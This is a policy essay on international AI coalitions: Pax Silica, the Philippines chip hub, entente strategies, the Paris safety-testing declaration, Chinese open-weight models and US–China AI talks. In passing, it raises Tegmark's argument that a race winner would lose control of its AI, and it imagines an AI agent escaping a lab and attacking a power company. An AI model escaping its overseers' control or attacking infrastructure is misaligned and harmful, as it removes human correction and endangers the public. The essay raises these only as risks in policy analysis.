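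Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. They agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and sensitive technologies, including goods, software and manufacturing know-how. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) describes five proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

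The first ten signatories of the AI pact did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, the two companies that makers of leading AI chips would find hardest to replace. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

The coalition has little money of its own. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of it had been appropriated or spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama. The ten signatories produce about two fifths of world output. If they also receive two fifths of the benefits, they would gain from paying for any public good whose worldwide benefits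 exceed about two and a half times its cost, so they could easily afford to spend more.

The founding declaration is non-binding, so no member is legally obliged to do anything. Washington has tried to make membership exclusive, however. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter from August warning the 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

### What members get

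Pax Silica could supply a few public goods. If its members open new mines and refineries for rare earths, buyers everywhere benefit from lower prices and a second source, unless the members reserve the output for themselves. Better customs technology in Panama could help any honest shipper.

Pax Silica's main promise is a club good, a benefit reserved for members. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which falls short of guaranteeing access. Four days after Singapore signed, a new Commerce Department rule began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore. Washington had reasons to worry about smuggling through the country, but membership offers little security if members still need permission case by case.

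Both declarations also commit members to work together to keep sensitive technology from outsiders. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. But Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", and accused opponents of using dependency as "a leash". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as competing with China over AI supply chains.

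Beijing objected at once. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not form "exclusive groupings". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, predicts that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose customers for the members' own companies. American firms have indeed lost customers. The complaint about exclusion is less convincing, because China itself limits its exports of rare earths and its companies' purchases of American chips.

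Judging by its first year, Pax Silica has few benefits to offer its members, and its plans for restriction are more definite than its plans for sharing. Bean, who supports it, found few tangible results and warned that it would fail without clear benefits for partners. It could still become a real supplier. Japan took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, and Pax Silica wants to do something similar for a whole industry, so one year is early to judge it.

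### The hub in the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host its first industrial hub, on about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. Le reports that the government estimates the hub will bring up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs. The country already tests and packages chips, which is the least profitable part of the business, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. hopes the hub will help it move into better-paid work.

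At full size, the hub would use up to 90 million liters of water a day, the amount used by 600,000 households. It would also use as much electricity as three coal power plants produce. Members of the Indigenous Aeta community say officials are already pressing them to leave their land. The government says that the site is public land, that nobody will lose a home, and that foreign investors will only be able to lease the site.

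More than 70 organizations have formed a network against the Pax Silica project in the Philippines, according to Maxwell. Police arrested more than 300 people on November 15, the day before President Trump arrived for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders, Giella (2026) reports in *Why Donald Trump’s AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines*. Opposition to the war in Iran also brought protesters out. CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) argues that foreign governments and companies would capture much of the value while the country supplied land, minerals and labor.

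Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the companies that would invest have not signed firm contracts. Even so, it shows a weakness in the usual theory, which treats each follower as one actor with one gain. A country can gain overall while voters near the hub lose. Marcos's only permitted term ends in 2028, long before a hub of this size could pay off.

### Sharing AI in return for support

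Several writers have proposed a more generous coalition. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and using their control of chips to keep outsiders from undercutting these efforts. A country that accepted the safety rules would get access to the technology.

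Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a harder version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In this "entente" strategy, democracies first gain a clear lead by securing their supply chains, expanding quickly and denying rivals chips and chipmaking machines. They then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that support them. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. Under this strategy, even the coalition's rivals would eventually do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

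He kept most of this, including the chip controls, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but put more weight on the danger that democracies would misuse AI themselves. He wanted firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

The physicist Max Tegmark argued against the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He said that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of the AI it had built. He wanted countries to set safety standards out of self-interest and to build narrower tools. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argued that a rival that believed the winner would dominate the world might attack before the race was over.

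The disagreement is partly about how much winning is worth. The numbers in the illustration below are what one country gets, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if the winner stays in control | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if the winner may lose control | 3 | 1 |

If the winner stays in control of its AI, racing is better whatever the rival does, and Amodei's entente strategy makes sense. If the winner may lose control, racing is better only against a rival who also races, so a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the second case is the real one, and they call it a trust dilemma. An entente makes the dilemma worse, because a country has little reason to expect restraint from rivals who openly plan to overpower it.

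Amodei could reply that China is racing anyway, and Beijing's spending on chips supports that claim. But his company has since called for limits on the speed of AI development, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model. The two sides are therefore closer than they were in 2024.

Followers have a different problem. They would support the coalition now, but most of the benefits would come later, when the coalition would need them less. How much this matters depends on what the coalition shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. The coalition can't easily take back chips it has delivered, but it can end access in minutes, as in June 2026, and stop payments in any budget. A proposal that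 gives followers chips early is therefore more credible than one that promises a share of future wealth, though it gives up more control.

### Groups without either giant

Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on November 9, 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed, but nine companies did, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits its signatories to publishing the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and creating a shared repository that anyone can use.

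The repository comes closer to a pure public good than anything Pax Silica has offered, and a small group can afford it. The nine countries produce about 14% of the world's output. If they also get 14% of the repository's benefit, they recover a cost of $100 million a year when it is worth about $714 million a year to the world, which is less than 0.001% of world output.

The same group would find it much harder to justify a free frontier model. If that cost $100 billion a year, the model's advantage over those that countries can already buy or download would have to be worth about $714 billion.

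Even the repository depends on developers giving testers access to their models. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, and neither did any Chinese developer. The signatories were more cautious about warnings than about tests. They recognized the value of sharing news of serious incidents but agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for doing so.

Medium-sized countries have also tried joint projects. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant powers and the giant cloud companies. The most substantial joint project is EuroHPC, a partnership through which the European Union and more than 30 countries buy supercomputers. Its largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and runs on about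 24,000 Nvidia chips.

Joint projects to build AI models have been far smaller. OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 European organizations are building open models for the continent's languages, started in 2025 with €37.4 million. Private investors put that much into American AI in a little over an hour, on average, that year.

Airbus is the favorite precedent among supporters of such projects. France and Germany founded it in 1970, when American companies dominated the airliner market, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. It succeeded even though its first airliner depended on American engines. But Airbus took 33 years to catch up, and an airliner design can sell for decades, whereas a frontier AI model is out of date within a year. A consortium would have a much more realistic goal if it accepted being a year behind and concentrated on languages and public services that large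 companies neglect.

### China's free models

Chinese developers already offer anyone models that are a few months behind the frontier. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all published the parameters of strong models, usually under licenses that allow commercial use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American models accounted for 15.8%, which put China ahead for the first time.

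Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automatic systems can download the same model thousands of times and one copy can serve a million people. A better measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many models. In a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenRouter found that Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. The average over the year was about 13%. OpenRouter's customers like to try new models, so the share among ordinary businesses was probably lower.

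Adoption of Chinese models is most striking where American companies sell little. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The national AI program of Singapore, an American ally, also switched from Meta's and Google's models to Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025 for a new version of its Southeast Asian language models.

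A published model is a public good, but users still need chips to run it, and its developer may choose not to publish the next version. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, a country that relies on their models could keep using the ones it has indefinitely, but it would fall further behind the frontier every month.

Developers who publish a model's weights also can no longer contain its dangerous abilities, because users can train away the safeguards. If Chinese developers publish a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they will help both poor countries and attackers find flaws in those countries' software.

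### What Beijing gains

China is short of chips, but open-weight models let it gain users without having to run the models for them. A bank in Nairobi that runs Qwen, for example, uses its own processors or rents them from an American company. Engineers learn to work with Chinese models, and competition from free models holds down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

Chinese models may also let Beijing influence what people read. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center is part of a rival government, but anyone can download the models and repeat the test.

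Free models earn Beijing goodwill but give it little power to threaten users, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model. They don't create the kind of dependence that gives Washington leverage over users of Fable, which makes China's offer more attractive to a country that fears coercion.

Customers who buy Chinese infrastructure depend on the seller for capacity and repairs. Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G mobile networks. Alibaba's cloud business has data centers in countries and cities including Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Mexico and Dubai, and announced plans in 2025 for its first in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. But China can't yet export as much AI hardware as the United States, because Huawei makes too few chips and Chinese companies want most of them.

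### A world organization in Shanghai

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Beijing says the organization would help developing countries build AI skills and would coordinate rules, and it describes AI as an international public good. The American letter drafted in August 2026 suggests that Washington expected some of its partners to be tempted to join the Chinese organization.

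China had already shown that it could gather support for this kind of offer. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. Training and advice cost little, so both countries could supply them without agreeing on much else. An organization that decided who got chips, or inspected Chinese laboratories, would test China's commitment much more, and China has not offered to host one.

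### If China took the lead

Companies tend to publish their models when they are behind. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 but kept later models closed once they led the field, and released another open-weight model only in August 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Meta published its Llama models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. When it began spending heavily to reach the frontier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released. Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, well before any Chinese company led the world.

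The Chinese government has done the same with technologies in which China leads. It restricts exports of rare earths and of the methods for processing them, and in 2025 it added methods for making battery materials. In January 2026 it began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, broke its technology export rules.

China would therefore probably release fewer free models if it took a clear lead. If its government also had plentiful chips, it would face the same temptations Washington faces today. For now, other countries have two suppliers, and China has to be generous because it is behind. These countries benefit from the rivalry whether or not either government intends it.

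### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After another summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

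Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

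An incident channel would be the most useful result, if both sides use it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory's control and attacks an American power company. Without a quick explanation, Washington might mistake an accident for an act of war. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, who reports it and how soon.

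"Guardrails" would require more than spoken promises. In a trust dilemma, each country holds back only if it thinks the other probably will too, and a promise changes that estimate very little. Counting chips, inspecting data centers or exchanging test results would change it more, but the United States and China have not agreed to any of these.

### How many suppliers each good needs

| Good | Who has to take part | Main obstacle |
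|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests | A few medium-sized countries | Access to closed models |
| Free models behind the frontier | One willing developer | It may stop once it leads |
| Repair of software flaws | American companies, with help from others | Users who don't install fixes |
| New sources of minerals and chips | A coalition such as Pax Silica | Money and at least a decade |
| Large amounts of compute | The United States and its chipmaking partners | Scarcity, and Washington's permission |
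| Warnings of AI incidents | A small group for its own incidents, both rivals for the most serious | Secrecy |
| Containing dangerous models | Both rivals, then anyone else who can build them | Verification |
| Limits on the speed of development | Both rivals | Fear that the other is cheating |

Countries that distrust Washington can get the first two goods without it, but they have no comparable alternative for compute, and no coalition of medium-sized countries will change that soon.

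The United States can't supply the last two goods alone, however large its lead, unless it could stop Chinese developers by force. China can't supply them alone either. Together they control most of the computing power behind frontier systems, so they are the only pair that could supply most of both goods by agreement. That agreement would need new members over time. As better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, developers in France, Japan or the Gulf could build models that only developers in the United States or China can train today.
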